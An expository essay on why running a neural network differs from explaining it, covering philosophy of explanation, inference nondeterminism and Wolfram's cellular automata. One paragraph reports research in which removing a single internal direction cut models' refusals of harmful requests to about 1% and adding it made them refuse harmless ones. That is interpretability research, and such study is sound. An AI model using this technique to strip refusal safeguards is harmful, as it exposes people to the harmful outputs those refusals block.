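# Computational irreducibility and the difference between simulating a neural network and explaining it

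## What running a trained network tells you

An artificial neural network is a computer program that turns one list of numbers into another by multiplying, adding and applying a simple cut-off, many times over. The numbers it multiplies by are its weights. A training procedure, rather than a programmer, sets the weights by starting from random values and adjusting them until the outputs come close to a set of examples. After training the weights stay fixed, and anyone who has them can inspect the whole program and compute its output for any input.

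People who have examined every value inside a trained network still say that they do not understand it. The physicist and software developer Stephen Wolfram, in *What's Really Going On in Machine Learning?*, trains a network with only about 100 adjustable numbers to reproduce a simple function, then plots every intermediate value. He then removes connections until each unit receives input from at most two others, which makes the whole computation easy to draw, but he still finds it hard to tell what is going on. Size can't be the only problem, since a hundred numbers fit on a sheet of paper. *The neuroconnectionist research programme* (Doerig, Sommers and colleagues, 2022) reports a similar criticism of neural networks used as models of the brain, that they are too complex to give true understanding. The paper defends these models but also remarks that one brain cannot serve as an explanation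 of another. In that sense, a perfect working copy of something we don't understand would itself need explaining.

Before asking what these people are missing, it helps to know what a run of a network consists of.

### Weights, layers and the forward pass

The basic unit of a network is the neuron. It multiplies each of its input numbers by a weight, adds the products and a constant called the bias, and applies a fixed function to the total, z. A common choice is max(0, z), which leaves a positive total unchanged and replaces a negative one with zero. Without this cut-off, extra layers would add nothing, because a stack of weighted sums is equivalent to a single weighted sum.

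Neurons come in layers. The first layer takes the input, the second takes the results of the first, and so on to the output. A forward pass is one computation from input to output with the weights fixed. The trace of that pass is the record of every intermediate value.

A language model is a large network of this kind that predicts the next piece of text. The program first cuts the text into tokens, which are short words or fragments of words, and looks up a list of numbers for each one. *Demystifying Numerical Instability in LLM Inference* (Zhu, Thai and colleagues, 2026) sets out the remaining steps for one family of models. In each layer, an operation called attention brings in information from earlier tokens, and then a block of neurons processes the result. The program adds the output of each step to the token's list of numbers and passes that list to the next layer. After the last layer,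 one more multiplication produces a score for every token in the vocabulary.

The pass ends with a set of scores. The program turns these into probabilities and picks a token, either at random in proportion to those probabilities or by taking the most probable one, which is called greedy decoding. It then appends the token to the text and runs the network again. An answer of 500 tokens takes about 500 passes, each depending on the tokens picked after earlier passes.

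The amount of computation in a pass is easy to estimate. Each weight in use takes part in roughly one multiplication and one addition per token, so the number of operations per token is about twice the number of weights in use. Kimi K3, a large model whose weights anyone can download, has 2.8 trillion weights according to its model card, *Kimi K3*. The model divides its blocks of neurons into 896 "experts", and a routing step picks 16 of these for each token, so each token uses only 104 billion weights. That comes to about 208 billion operations per token, which would take a person doing one operation a second some 6,600 years.

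The estimate leaves out the comparisons that attention makes between tokens. Their number grows with the length of the text, and *DeepSeek-V4* (DeepSeek-AI, 2026) describes attention as the main computational bottleneck for extremely long texts. The trace is also large. Kimi K3 has 93 layers and passes a running list of 7,168 numbers from layer to layer, which comes to about 670,000 numbers per token, not counting the values computed inside each layer.

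### A network small enough to run by hand

None of this can be checked on paper for a model of that size, so a toy will be useful. The parity chain is a network that takes a string of bits (zeros and ones) and outputs 1 when the string holds an odd number of ones, and 0 otherwise. For two bits, x1 and x2, it needs two neurons and a final sum:

h1 = max(0, x1 + x2)

h2 = max(0, x1 + x2 − 1)

output = h1 − 2·h2

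There are only four possible inputs:

| x1 | x2 | h1 | h2 | output |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 1 | 1 | 2 | 1 | 0 |

The first neuron counts the ones. The second stays at zero unless both bits are 1, and in that case its weight of −2 cancels the count.

Two-bit units can be chained to compute the parity of longer strings. Suppose the parity of the first few bits is already available as a single bit p. If the next bit is 0, the parity stays at p; if it is 1, the parity flips. The two-bit unit does this when its inputs are p and the next bit. A chain of n − 1 units therefore computes the parity of n bits. The first unit takes x1 and x2 as inputs, and each later unit takes the previous output and the next bit. (In a strictly layered network, extra neurons have to carry the unused bits forward, which they can do because max(0, x)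 returns a bit unchanged.) Not counting that copying, each unit uses six elementary operations: one addition, two subtractions, one multiplication and two cut-offs. The chain therefore uses 6(n − 1) operations, and its units must run in order because none can start until the previous one has finished.

For the five-bit input 1 1 0 1 0 the chain has four units, and its trace looks like this:

| Unit | Previous parity | Fresh bit | h1 | h2 | Output |
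|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 (this is x1) | 1 | 2 | 1 | 0 |
| 2 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 3 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 4 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |

The final output is 1, as it should be for a string with three ones.

### What one run leaves open

The run produced one output and its trace. Someone who sees only that the input 1 1 0 1 0 gives 1 can rule out half of the rules the network might be computing. There are 32 five-bit inputs, so there are 2³², or about 4.3 billion, ways to assign a 0 or a 1 to each of them, and about 2.1 billion of these are consistent with the run. They include parity, "output 1 when most of the bits are ones" and "copy the first bit". A second run on 1 1 1 1 0 would distinguish parity, which gives 0, from the other two, which give 1. Running all 32 inputs would identify the rule for strings of this length.

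That remedy becomes impractical as inputs get longer. A chain for 100 bits has about 10³⁰ possible inputs. A language model with Kimi K3's vocabulary of 160,000 tokens has about 10⁵² possible inputs of ten tokens. Most of these are gibberish, but nobody has a list of the ones that matter.

Someone who has a network can examine its weights as well as its outputs, and for the parity chain the weights are enough to work out the rule. They show that each unit flips its running value when the new bit is 1 and otherwise leaves it unchanged, from which a reader can easily see that the output depends on whether the number of 1s is odd or even. But this takes reasoning about the weights, and running the network any number of times is no substitute. The trace above contains only zeros, ones and a single 2. It doesn't show that oddness matters, or why changing the third bit would have changed the answer.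 Someone who understands the rule can tell at once how changing a bit would affect the answer for a string of any length, while someone who only has the program must run it again.

The chain is also easier to explain than a trained network, because a person chose each of its weights for a reason. The −2, for example, is there to cancel a count. Training instead adjusts the weights to bring the outputs closer to the examples, and we have to find out afterwards whether those weights follow any rule a person could state.

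### How exactly the output is fixed

In theory, a trained network's weights and input completely determine its output, but on real machines the same weights and input can produce different outputs, and the differences are larger than one might expect.

Computers store most of a network's values with a limited number of significant digits. With three digits, 1230 + 23.4 comes out as 1250. What gets lost depends on the order of the additions. On an ordinary computer, (0.1 + 10²⁰) − 10²⁰ gives 0, while 0.1 + (10²⁰ − 10²⁰) gives 0.1. A forward pass contains a huge number of long sums, and the hardware splits them up in whatever way is fastest. If the two highest-scoring tokens are almost tied, a tiny difference in rounding can decide which one is chosen. Every later pass takes the chosen token as input, so the texts from two runs on the same prompt may then diverge permanently.

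In *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (Thinking Machines, 2025), Horace He sent a large open-weight model the same request for information about the physicist Richard Feynman 1,000 times, with random sampling switched off. The model returned 80 different texts. All 1,000 responses were identical for the first 102 tokens. They diverged at the 103rd, where 992 gave Feynman's birthplace as "Queens, New York" and 8 gave it as "New York City".

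*Give Me FP32 or Give Me Death?* (Yuan, Li and colleagues, 2025) measured how much such drift affects test results. It ran four models with greedy decoding under 12 set-ups, combining two types of graphics processor, two or four processors, and three batch sizes (the number of requests processed together). Results varied most for a 7-billion-weight model that reasons at length before answering. In the common 16-bit number format, its accuracy on a set of 30 competition problems had a standard deviation of 9.15 percentage points across the set-ups. That is roughly three problems, so the small test exaggerates the swing a little, but the length of the answers also varied, with an average standard deviation of about 9,200 tokens. On a larger mathematics test, over 90% of the model's answers diverged between set-ups. With 32-bit numbers only 2.2% did, and on the 30 problems the variation disappeared.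 The margins between candidate words can be very thin. In one run "know" led "have" by 49.75% to 43.91%, while in the run paired with it "have" led by 46.65% to 46.64%.

Sources disagree about the cause. Yuan and colleagues point to parallel threads, whose scheduling can change the order of a sum. Thinking Machines quotes that passage but rejects it as an explanation of the forward pass, because the same matrix multiplication on the same processor gives identical bits every time. It attributes the differences to batching instead. The machine splits the sums differently depending on how many requests arrive together, so other users' requests affect the answer. The evidence for this is good. When Horace He replaced the routines with ones that add in the same order regardless of batch size, all 1,000 texts came out identical.

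Newer measurements agree and suggest that most of the drift is harmless. Xin, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *Detent*, gave two models 1,319 school-level mathematics problems under three levels of server load, again with greedy decoding. For one model, the text changed on 790 problems but the final answer changed on only 33; for the other, the counts were 484 and 16. Changing the hardware and number format can alter answers more often. Zhu and colleagues found that, across three types of processor, between 8% and 17% of 16-bit answers to medical, legal and financial problems differed from a 32-bit reference run, depending on the model. When all three processors used 32-bit arithmetic, about 0.01% of answers differed.

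This only modestly weakens the claim that the network is "exactly known". The weights define one mathematical function, and each machine computes a slightly different approximation to it. To reproduce a run to the last bit, engineers have to fix the number format, the hardware and the order of the sums along with the weights. They can do that, but it slows the network down. Xin and colleagues found that the standard deterministic modes of two serving programs took 1.67 to 10.3 times the usual time per token, while their own method took 1.04 to 1.17 times. The parity chain doesn't have this problem, since its values are small whole numbers that computers store without rounding.

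Rounding doesn't account for the original puzzle either. Wolfram's hundred-weight network would be no clearer if it ran identically on every computer, and the 1,000 matching texts about Feynman don't show why the model wrote "Queens". Even with the arithmetic fixed, someone who has a network can compute any single output by running it and still be unable to say why it came out as it did. This leaves open what an explanation would add to the run, and whether every trained network must have one. Some of their behavior could be computationally irreducible, in Wolfram's phrase, meaning that there is no quicker way to reach the outcome than carrying out the steps.

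## What an explanation adds to a prediction

People who ask why a network behaves as it does may want different things. Some want the reason for a single output, such as why the parity chain gives 1 for 1 1 0 1 0. Others want to know why a pattern holds across inputs, such as why changing any one bit always changes the chain's answer. Still others want to know why a network does well on inputs it wasn't trained on.

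An answer to one of these questions may leave the others open. Suppose someone changes the weight −2 to −1 in every unit of the parity chain. Each unit then gives 0, 1, 1, 1 for its four possible inputs instead of 0, 1, 1, 0, and the chain outputs 1 whenever the string contains a 1. For 1 1 0 1 0, the altered chain still outputs 1. Changing the −2 therefore doesn't affect this output, although the pattern across inputs depends on that weight.

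The weights determine the chain's output for every string, but success on new data also depends on which outputs are correct for the task. If the task were to say whether most of the bits are ones, the chain would be right on 22 of the 32 five-bit strings, and nobody could work out that score from the weights alone. An explanation of why a trained network succeeds has to connect its weights to the task and to whatever produces the new inputs.

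Philosophers of science disagree about what an explanation is, and a forward pass does well by some of their theories and badly by others.

### Explanation as deduction

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Scientific Explanation* traces the recent discussion to a theory most influentially stated by the philosopher Carl Hempel. Hempel and Oppenheim (1948), in *Studies in the Logic of Explanation*, begin by distinguishing asking "why?" from asking only "what?". On their theory, explaining an event means deducing the statement that it happened from true premises, at least one of which is a law of nature. Hempel gives the example of an astronomer who deduces the position of Mars on a later date from the laws of mechanics and the present positions, velocities and masses of Mars and the Sun.

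Predictions can have the same form as explanations. Hempel (1962), in *Deductive-Nomological vs. Statistical Explanation*, describes both as deductions from general laws and particular facts. They differ in whether the person making the argument already knows that the event has happened. If this is right, a prediction of this kind needs nothing added to become an explanation.

A forward pass seems to qualify as a deductive explanation. Its premises are the weights, the input and the rule that each neuron applies, and the output follows from them by arithmetic. In *Simulations, explication, compréhension* (2017), the philosopher Cyrille Imbert reaches the same conclusion about computer simulations in general. Each state of the computer leads to the next by an explicit rule, so a run is a chain of valid deductions. A run may even be stricter than most explanations people give. When someone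 says that the inkwell fell because a knee hit the desk, Hempel calls this only a sketch of an explanation, because the listener has to fill in how hard the knee hit and what the desk did. The programmer of a simulation has to write down every premise, because the computer can't fill in missing ones.

False premises are less of a problem for a forward pass than for most simulations. In the narrow sense used in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Computer Simulations in Science*, a simulation explores the approximate behavior of a mathematical model, usually of something outside the computer. Such models often simplify, so some of their premises are false. A network is already a program, so a forward pass carries out the network's own steps, apart from the rounding differences described earlier.

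Hempel's requirement that an explanation include a law is harder to meet, because weights are facts about one device, not laws of nature. A strict follower of Hempel could add the physics of the processor to the premises, which would make the deduction enormously longer. A less strict follower could accept the neurons' rules in place of laws, since they hold for every input. By that looser standard, a forward pass fully explains its output.

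Most philosophers think that a valid deduction from true premises, including a law of nature, can fail to explain its conclusion. The usual example, credited to Sylvain Bromberger, is a flagpole. When the sun is 45 degrees above the horizon, a 10-meter pole casts a 10-meter shadow. We can deduce the shadow's length from the pole's height, the sun's angle and the fact that light travels in straight lines, and this explains the length. We can also deduce the pole's height from the shadow's length, the angle and the same law. That deduction is equally valid and its premises are equally true, but it doesn't explain the height, because the shadow doesn't cause the pole to be 10 meters tall.

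The parity chain also allows a deduction that doesn't explain its conclusion. If we hide the third bit of the input 1 1 0 1 0 but keep the output, 1, we can deduce the hidden bit. The four visible bits contain three ones, which is already odd, so the hidden bit must be 0. This deduction uses the same weights as the forward pass, but the bit is 0 because somebody typed a 0, not because of the output. The forward pass does run from causes to effects, but Hempel's conditions don't require that. So if the run explains anything, it does so for a reason that his theory leaves out.

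In *How Computational Models Predict the Behavior of Complex Systems*, Symons and Boschetti (2012) point out that many different histories of a model can end in the same state. Running the model forward from a known state gives one answer, while working backward may give many. For example, 16 of the 32 five-bit inputs to the parity chain produce an output of 1. Symons and Boschetti therefore advise caution about accounts of the past that rely on a model having reached the right end point. They also argue that a model's explanatory value depends largely on how well it predicts. Predictive accuracy is plausible as a minimum requirement, but an exact copy of a network meets it perfectly and still leaves the network unexplained.

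A second counterexample concerns relevance. Henry Kyburg imagined someone casting a spell on a sample of salt. All salt under a spell dissolves in water, this sample is under a spell, and therefore it dissolves. The premises are true in the sense that the salt would dissolve, and the argument is valid, but the spell doesn't explain why the salt dissolves. The same problem arises if we attach a thousand neurons to the parity chain and the program multiplies their results by zero. A full run would compute them all and record them in the trace, and the deduction would still be valid.

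Wesley Salmon, who wanted to replace Hempel's laws with causes, asked why irrelevant premises are harmless in an argument but fatal to an explanation. Imbert thinks "fatal" is too strong, because someone who says that salt dissolved because it was put under a spell and placed in water still knows that salt dissolves when both conditions hold, but doesn't know that it would have dissolved without the spell.

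Causal theories of explanation face the same difficulty as theories based on laws. On Salmon's theory, an explanation shows how an event fits into the network of causes that led to it, and few things do this more completely than a trace. Imbert describes a gas that starts out hot in some places and cold in others and settles at an even 300 kelvin. A simulation could follow every molecule through this process, but statistical physics shows that 300 kelvin is the equilibrium temperature and that such systems tend toward equilibrium. This seems the better explanation, because the particular collisions made no difference to the final temperature.

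### Asking what would have happened otherwise

James Woodward's *Making Things Happen* (2003) builds a theory of explanation on such differences. An explanation has to show what would have happened if things had been different, by relating the outcome to other variables in a way that stays correct when someone intervenes on them. An intervention changes one variable in a way that can affect the outcome only through that variable. This deals with both counterexamples. A taller pole would cast a longer shadow, but changing the shadow by moving the light would not change the pole, so the shadow doesn't explain the pole's height. The spell doesn't explain the outcome either, because the same thing would happen without it.

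By this standard, a single forward pass is not an explanation, because its trace records only what happened. Someone who has the program can correctly answer one what-if question each time they change a bit of the input, or a value inside the network, and run it again. For a 100-bit string, trying every single-bit change takes 100 more runs and trying every pair takes 4,950, and the resulting long list still needs an explanation.

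For the parity chain, a look at one unit can replace all these runs. Each unit, as described earlier, passes on the previous parity when the next bit is 0 and reverses it when that bit is 1. Either way, a unit that receives the opposite parity produces the opposite output. Now flip one bit anywhere in the string. The output of the unit that takes in this bit flips, so the input to the next unit flips, and so on down to the last one. (The same holds for the very first bit, which serves as the initial parity.)

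If a network computes parity, flipping any one bit flips its final output, in a string of any length. Flipping two bits leaves the output unchanged, and so does rearranging the bits. The explanation "it computes parity" adds these facts to the trace. It saves little work on any one string, since a person who counts the ones must still look at every bit. An explanation can therefore be useful without being a shortcut, because it lets us answer what-if questions without starting again for each one.

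For strings of a fixed length, a patient person could get all the same answers by running the program. But no finite number of runs covers strings of every length, whereas the argument about a single unit does. Even for five bits, running all 32 inputs would establish that a flip always changes the output without showing which feature of the units is responsible. Woodward allows that explanations can be better or worse according to how many what-if questions they answer. By that standard, the runnable network ranks well above a single run, and the rule together with the reason for it ranks higher still.

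### Unification and the use of one argument many times

In *Explanatory Unification and the Causal Structure of the World* (1989), Philip Kitcher argues that science explains by deriving as many facts as possible from as few patterns of argument as possible. The derivations of Venus's orbit and Earth's orbit follow one pattern with different numbers filled in, and the same pattern also covers the tides. On his account, a derivation explains something if it belongs to the set of derivations that best unifies our beliefs.

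A forward pass unifies the outputs of a single network well, since one procedure yields the output for every input, and it would be hard to be more economical than that. It is less successful at unifying different networks. "Multiply, add and cut off" applies to all of them, but with the weights left blank it could yield almost any table of outputs, and Kitcher wants patterns that are strict enough to rule things out. The parity rule meets this requirement better, and it covers the chain, other networks that compute parity with different weights, and a stairwell lamp with several switches, where flipping any switch changes whether the lamp is on. Simulating all of these would give a separate derivation for each and no indication that they belong together.

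Imbert makes a similar point about physics. Kepler's second law says that the line from the Sun to a planet sweeps out equal areas in equal times. Newton's derivation assumes only that the one force on the planet points toward the Sun, that a force changes a body's motion in the direction of the force, and that a body with no force on it moves in a straight line at constant speed. It leaves out much of Newton's second law, including how large the change in motion is. The area law would therefore still hold if forces had different effects, as long as these assumptions were true. A simulation of Mars would also produce equal areas, but it would use the whole of Newton's second law and would not show which part mattered.

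Newton's derivation answers what Imbert calls "would-still" questions, which are questions about what could change without changing the result. Imbert distinguishes these from Woodward's what-if questions. Simulations are good for answering what-if questions because a programmer can vary the starting conditions at will. But each run depends on a very detailed description of one case, so simulations are bad for answering would-still questions.

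### Seeing the answer without calculating

For Henk de Regt and Dennis Dieks, understanding depends partly on the scientist. In *A Contextual Approach to Scientific Understanding* (2005), they propose that a theory is intelligible to scientists who can recognize its characteristic consequences without exact calculation. On their account, understanding a phenomenon requires a theory that is intelligible in this sense and meets the usual standards of logic and evidence. Imbert connects this with a remark by the physicist Paul Dirac, which Richard Feynman passed on to students. Dirac said he understood an equation when he had a way to figure out what its solutions were like without solving it.

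Just running the network fails this test almost by definition, because the run is the exact calculation. The parity rule passes easily, since anyone who knows it can see that a string of a thousand ones gives 0 and that adding zeros to the end never changes the output.

This criterion depends on people's abilities in a way the earlier ones don't. A theory may be intelligible to a specialist but not to a student, and an engineer who has watched a network for months may be able to guess its outputs quite well without knowing why it produces them. This familiarity isn't enough for de Regt and Dieks, because it isn't based on a theory. It is still useful, and Imbert suggests that people lose part of it when a machine reasons for them. Someone who has worked through an argument can adapt it to a new case or notice that a case falls under it, which someone who has only received the result of a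 simulation often can't do.

### Why a complete run can disappoint

Simulations can meet many of the conditions that philosophers have set for explanation, yet scientists often say that a simulation reproduces a phenomenon without explaining it. Imbert attributes this unease mainly to simulations containing too much information and being too long for anyone to survey.

Imbert's example of excess information is a sea whose level slowly falls. Islands appear and eventually join, so that a person could walk from one continent to another. At this threshold, the statistics of the land follow fixed numbers called critical exponents. A simulation of one particular coastline can produce the right numbers. But mathematical proofs show that they depend on only a few features, such as the number of dimensions, and hardly at all on the shape of the coast or the way the water retreats. Someone who had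 only the simulation might reasonably think that all those details helped determine the numbers.

It is hard to know when everything irrelevant has been removed from an explanation. To prove that a premise is necessary, one must show that no derivation would work without it or with only part of it, and proofs of impossibility are difficult. Imbert concludes that people are entitled to be suspicious of any explanation that relies on a great deal of information, but that the suspicion may often be mistaken. Some events, such as a tornado forming in one exact place, may depend on a great many details. The main problem with simulations as explanations may be that nobody can confirm when they are good ones.

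A different complaint is that simulations are too long to grasp. Anyone can check a single step, but nobody can keep the whole simulation in mind, which the philosopher Paul Humphreys calls epistemic opacity. Some mathematical proofs are nearly as hard to grasp. Most mathematicians can't follow Andrew Wiles's proof of Fermat's last theorem, but Wiles could present it in three lectures because it has intermediate results that one can state and connect. A simulation often has no such stages, only long and repetitive arithmetic. Sometimes a shorter argument exists and the researcher has failed to find it. In other cases there may be no shorter argument, and Imbert thinks that scientists usually can't tell which is the case.

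Both complaints, about length and about irrelevance, apply to a large language model. Someone who asks why Kimi K3 chose a particular word would find hundreds of thousands of numbers in the trace for that one token. The complaint about irrelevance seems more serious. A person can look over the trace of Wolfram's hundred-weight network in a minute and still be puzzled by it. A shorter run wouldn't help unless someone could also say which numbers mattered and why.

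### Two systems with the same behavior

A prediction can also fall short of an explanation when two systems do the same thing in different ways. In *The price of knowing how a network computes*, He, Wu and colleagues (2026) built such a pair from small noisy units, each of which holds a 0 or a 1. One system is a recurrent network of four units, which feed back into each other. At every tick, each unit computes the parity of the other three, and the units get it right with probabilities of 0.78, 0.80, 0.83 and 0.85. The other system is a feed-forward chain, in which values travel one way only. A coin toss sets its first unit at each tick, and every later unit copies the one before it, correctly with a probability of about 0.697.

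An experimenter sets the first unit, waits two ticks, and reads the first unit of the recurrent network or the third unit of the chain. In both systems, the reading matches the original setting with probability of about 0.578, whatever values the other units had at the start.

It is easy to see why the chain behaves like this, since the third unit holds a copy of a copy. The recurrent network gets there by cancellation. After two ticks its first unit holds the parity of what the other three held after one tick, and each of those values was itself a parity. Ignoring the noise, and writing x1 to x4 for the starting values, the first unit ends up with the parity of

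(x1 + x3 + x4) + (x1 + x2 + x4) + (x1 + x2 + x3) = 3·x1 + 2·(x2 + x3 + x4)

The second term is always even, so the total is odd exactly when x1 is 1. The network has copied its first unit, although no individual unit copies anything. He and colleagues then chose the chain's error rate so that the noise would also match.

An experimenter who only sets the input and reads the output after two ticks cannot tell these systems apart, however many trials they run, but one who also records the interior can. With a sensor that misreads one trial in ten, recording a single interior unit gives average odds of 20 to 1 in favor of the right system after about 17 trials, and recording all four units does so after about four.

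He and colleagues derive these figures from a general result about claims of the form "this network works in such-and-such a way". They define an information distance, D*, as the evidence per trial that separates the real mechanism from the nearest one that would make the claim false, when the experimenter chooses the best mix of trials. If D* is zero, as it is for the twins when only behavior is available, no experiment can establish the claim. Otherwise a test that is certain to confirm the true claim eventually, and that has a probability of at most α of confirming a false one, needs on average at least

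ln(1/α) / D*

trials. At an error rate of 5%, the top of the fraction is about 3, so a distance of 0.01 means at least 300 trials.

The twins behave alike only at a delay of two ticks, so an experimenter who read them after one tick or three could eventually tell them apart from the outside. Anyone with the wiring diagrams wouldn't need trials at all. But He and colleagues prove that, for any delay one chooses, every recurrent network of this type has a feed-forward twin that behaves the same way at that delay. Running the twin forward would then correctly predict the original's behavior at that delay while giving a false account of how the original works. Hempel's requirement that premises be true excludes such an account, but successful predictions don't reveal that the premises are false.

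Trained networks can produce the same outputs by different internal means, even when nobody designs them to. He and colleagues trained 30 small recurrent networks, each with six internal units, to report the parity of six-bit strings, and all 30 reached 100% accuracy. To find out which units carried the parity, they ran a network separately on two different sets of three bits, copied the values of some units from the second run into the first, let the network finish the string, and checked whether the answer now fitted the second set. The smallest group of units that passed this test more than 90% of the time had two units in ten of the networks, three in nineteen and four in one. The statement "it computes parity" is true of all 30 networks and explains what their outputs have in common, but not how any of them computes it.

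The same kind of experiment gives answers to what-if questions about language models. He and colleagues studied five models that refused between 65% and 91% of a set of 572 harmful requests. A "direction" is a particular weighted combination of the numbers that a model passes from layer to layer. Removing one such direction cut refusals to at most 1.4% of the requests. Adding a direction to those numbers during harmless requests made the models refuse at least 94.5% of them. Certifying that removing a direction would stop more than 90% of refusals took between 120 and 200 queries per model. This is the kind of explanation Woodward has in mind, and it covers a regularity across many inputs. It shows what refusal depends on, but not how the model comes to produce that direction for one request and not another.

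### Explaining the network and explaining the world

Scientists often care less about a network than about what they can learn from it. If a network detects skin cancer in photographs, a programmer may ask why it labeled one picture as melanoma, while a doctor may ask why spots that look like this tend to be melanoma. The doctor's question is about skin, and explaining the network's weights doesn't by itself answer it.

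Emily Sullivan argues in *Understanding from Machine Learning Models* (2022) that answering the doctor's question depends more on the evidence connecting the model to the phenomenon than on how transparent the network is. Sullivan calls a lack of such evidence "link uncertainty". There is plenty of evidence for skin cancer, because medical research had tied the appearance of a spot to the disease long before anyone trained a network on it. Sullivan contrasts this with a network that guessed people's sexual orientation from photographs of their faces. Its developers took the result as support for a theory about hormones before birth, but little independent evidence connected the facial features to that cause. Grooming or the choice of photograph could have produced the same success.

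Even a model that is easy to understand may not explain the system it represents. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes a simulation by the economist Thomas Schelling, in which two groups live on the squares of a chessboard and move when too few of their neighbors belong to their own group. Even a mild preference for similar neighbors can turn a mixed board into a fully segregated one. The rules are simple, but they explain why a real city is segregated only if its residents move for similar reasons, which we can't learn from the simulation alone.

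Imbert is more doubtful about what we can learn from a network's success. A model with enough adjustable numbers can easily reproduce almost any set of observations, and very different designs can perform the same task. For instance, a network that matches people's answers on a memory test may not work the way their brains do. The parity twins show on a small scale how this can happen.

The two kinds of explanation are also hard to keep fully apart. Suppose dermatologists tend to lay a ruler beside the spots that worry them, and the network's output depends mostly on whether the picture contains a ruler. The medical evidence about how melanomas look would be just as good, but it would support a connection that the network doesn't use. To rule this out, someone has to find out what the output depends on, for example by removing the ruler from the photographs and running the network again.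 Sullivan may well be right that a doctor doesn't need to understand every weight, but the doctor does need some what-if answers about the network before using it to explain anything about skin.

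## Computational irreducibility and its definitions

The parity rule explains the parity chain but hardly speeds it up. Other systems allow large shortcuts. With Kepler's laws, an astronomer can work out roughly where Mars will be in a hundred years without calculating its position for every day in between. Wolfram claims that many systems, including some with very simple rules, are computationally irreducible and so allow no such shortcut. He developed the idea using cellular automata, which are easier to draw than neural networks and have even simpler parts.

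### Cellular automata and their numbers

John von Neumann and Stanislaw Ulam invented cellular automata in the 1940s. The simplest kind is an endless row of cells, each black or white. At every step all the cells update together, and a cell's new color depends only on its own color and the colors of its two immediate neighbors. With 1 for black and 0 for white, three neighboring cells can form eight patterns, from 111 down to 000. A rule assigns a new color to each pattern, so there are 2⁸ = 256 possible rules. Wolfram numbers them by writing the eight new colors in a fixed order and reading the result as a binary number:

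| Left, center, right | 111 | 110 | 101 | 100 | 011 | 010 | 001 | 000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rule 90 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Rule 30 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 |

The string 01011010 is 90 in binary, and 00011110 is 30. Under Rule 90, a cell turns black when exactly one of its two neighbors was black. This rule is the two-bit unit of the parity chain, with the left and right neighbors as its inputs. Under Rule 30, a cell takes its left neighbor's color if it and its right neighbor were both white, and the opposite color otherwise.

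### The principle behind the idea

In his short 1985 paper *Undecidability and Intractability in Theoretical Physics*, Wolfram proposed treating physical processes as computations. A physicist who predicts a process with a formula reaches the result in fewer operations than the process takes. Wolfram argued that this works only when the process is computationally simpler than the physicist's methods, and suggested that such cases may be the exception.

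His 2002 book *A New Kind of Science* develops this over about 1,200 pages, largely from computer experiments with simple programs. Its central claim, the Principle of Computational Equivalence, is that almost every process whose behavior is not obviously simple carries out a computation of equivalent sophistication. The standard of sophistication is universality, which means that a system can perform any computation a computer can, given the right starting state. Matthew Cook proved that one of the 256 simple rules, Rule 110, is universal.

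Wolfram derives irreducibility from his Principle of Computational Equivalence. Anyone who makes a prediction has to use some computing system, whether a brain, a formula or a machine. If the system they want to predict is just as sophisticated, he reasons, they can't expect to get the result any faster than by following its steps.

### Rule 90 and its shortcut

If we start Rule 90 from a single black cell, we can find the color of a cell further down by counting the routes to it. A route starts at the black cell and moves down one row at a time, shifting one place left or right at each step. The number of routes to any cell is the sum of the numbers for the two cells diagonally above it. That sum is odd when exactly one of the two numbers is odd, just as Rule 90 makes a cell black when exactly one of the two cells diagonally above it is black. So a cell is black when an odd number of routes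 lead to it.

The number of routes with k moves to the right in t steps is the binomial coefficient C(t, k), the number of ways to choose which k of the t moves go right. A theorem of the nineteenth-century mathematician Ernst Kummer implies that C(t, k) is odd exactly when k and t − k, written in binary, never have a 1 in the same place.

When t = 6 and k = 4, four moves right and two moves left end two places to the right of the start. In binary, 4 is 100 and 2 is 010. They have no 1 in the same position, so the cell is black, and C(6, 4) = 15 is odd. When k = 3, both numbers are 011. They have 1s in the same two positions, so the center cell at step 6 is white, and C(6, 3) = 20 is even.

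For a cell at step one million, the test compares two numbers of at most 20 binary digits, while running the automaton that far takes on the order of a trillion cell updates. The test also helps us see the pattern without calculating. At steps 2, 4, 8, 16 and so on, for instance, only the two outermost cells are black, because any two smaller numbers that add up to a power of two have a 1 in the same binary position.

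### Rule 30 and the three prize questions

Rule 30 also starts simply, with 1, 111, 11001 and 1101111 as its first four rows from a single black cell. The left side of the pattern settles into regular stripes, but the rest looks random. The center column begins 1 1 0 1 1 1 0 0 1 1 0, and nobody has found a formula for it.

Rule 30 differs by one term from Rule 150, which mathematicians can analyze completely. With p, q and r for the three cells from left to right, Rule 150 gives the parity of p + q + r, and Rule 30 gives the parity of p + q + r + qr. Under a rule that only adds, such as Rule 150, the pattern from two black cells is the two separate patterns laid over each other, with any cell that is black in both turning white. Route counting depends on this property, which Rule 30 lacks because the product qr makes the effect of one cell depend on the color of the cell beside it.

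Wolfram (2019), in *Announcing the Rule 30 Prizes*, offered $30,000 in total for the answers to three questions about the center column:

1. Does the column never settle into a repeating sequence?
2. Does the share of black cells approach exactly one half?
3. Does finding the nth cell take at least on the order of n operations?

Wolfram expects the answer to each question to be yes. The column's first billion cells don't repeat, and 500,025,038 of them are black and 499,974,962 are white. The column has passed every statistical test of randomness he has tried, and he tried and failed to find a neural network that could compute it with less computation.

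The third question comes closest to irreducibility, but a yes would not rule out a method much faster than running Rule 30 directly. Running the rule for n steps takes on the order of n² updates, and the answer could still be yes if a method needed only n^1.5 operations. Wolfram calls the threshold of n somewhat arbitrary and knows of no method with an exponent below 2. His formal version is also a little stronger than the plain one. It states that no machine can find every cell in a number of steps that stays below a fixed multiple of n, so a method that took 5n steps would refute the formal version but not the plain one.

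All three questions appear to be still open in December 2026. Papers from September describe them as open, and there is no sign of a solution since. On the first question, Erica Jen showed in 1986 that at most one column of the pattern can ever become periodic, so the center column could still be the exception. *Finite Configurations Cannot Generate a Constant Trace in Rule 30* (Condrey, 2026) ruled out the simplest kind of repetition, in which the column stays one color forever.

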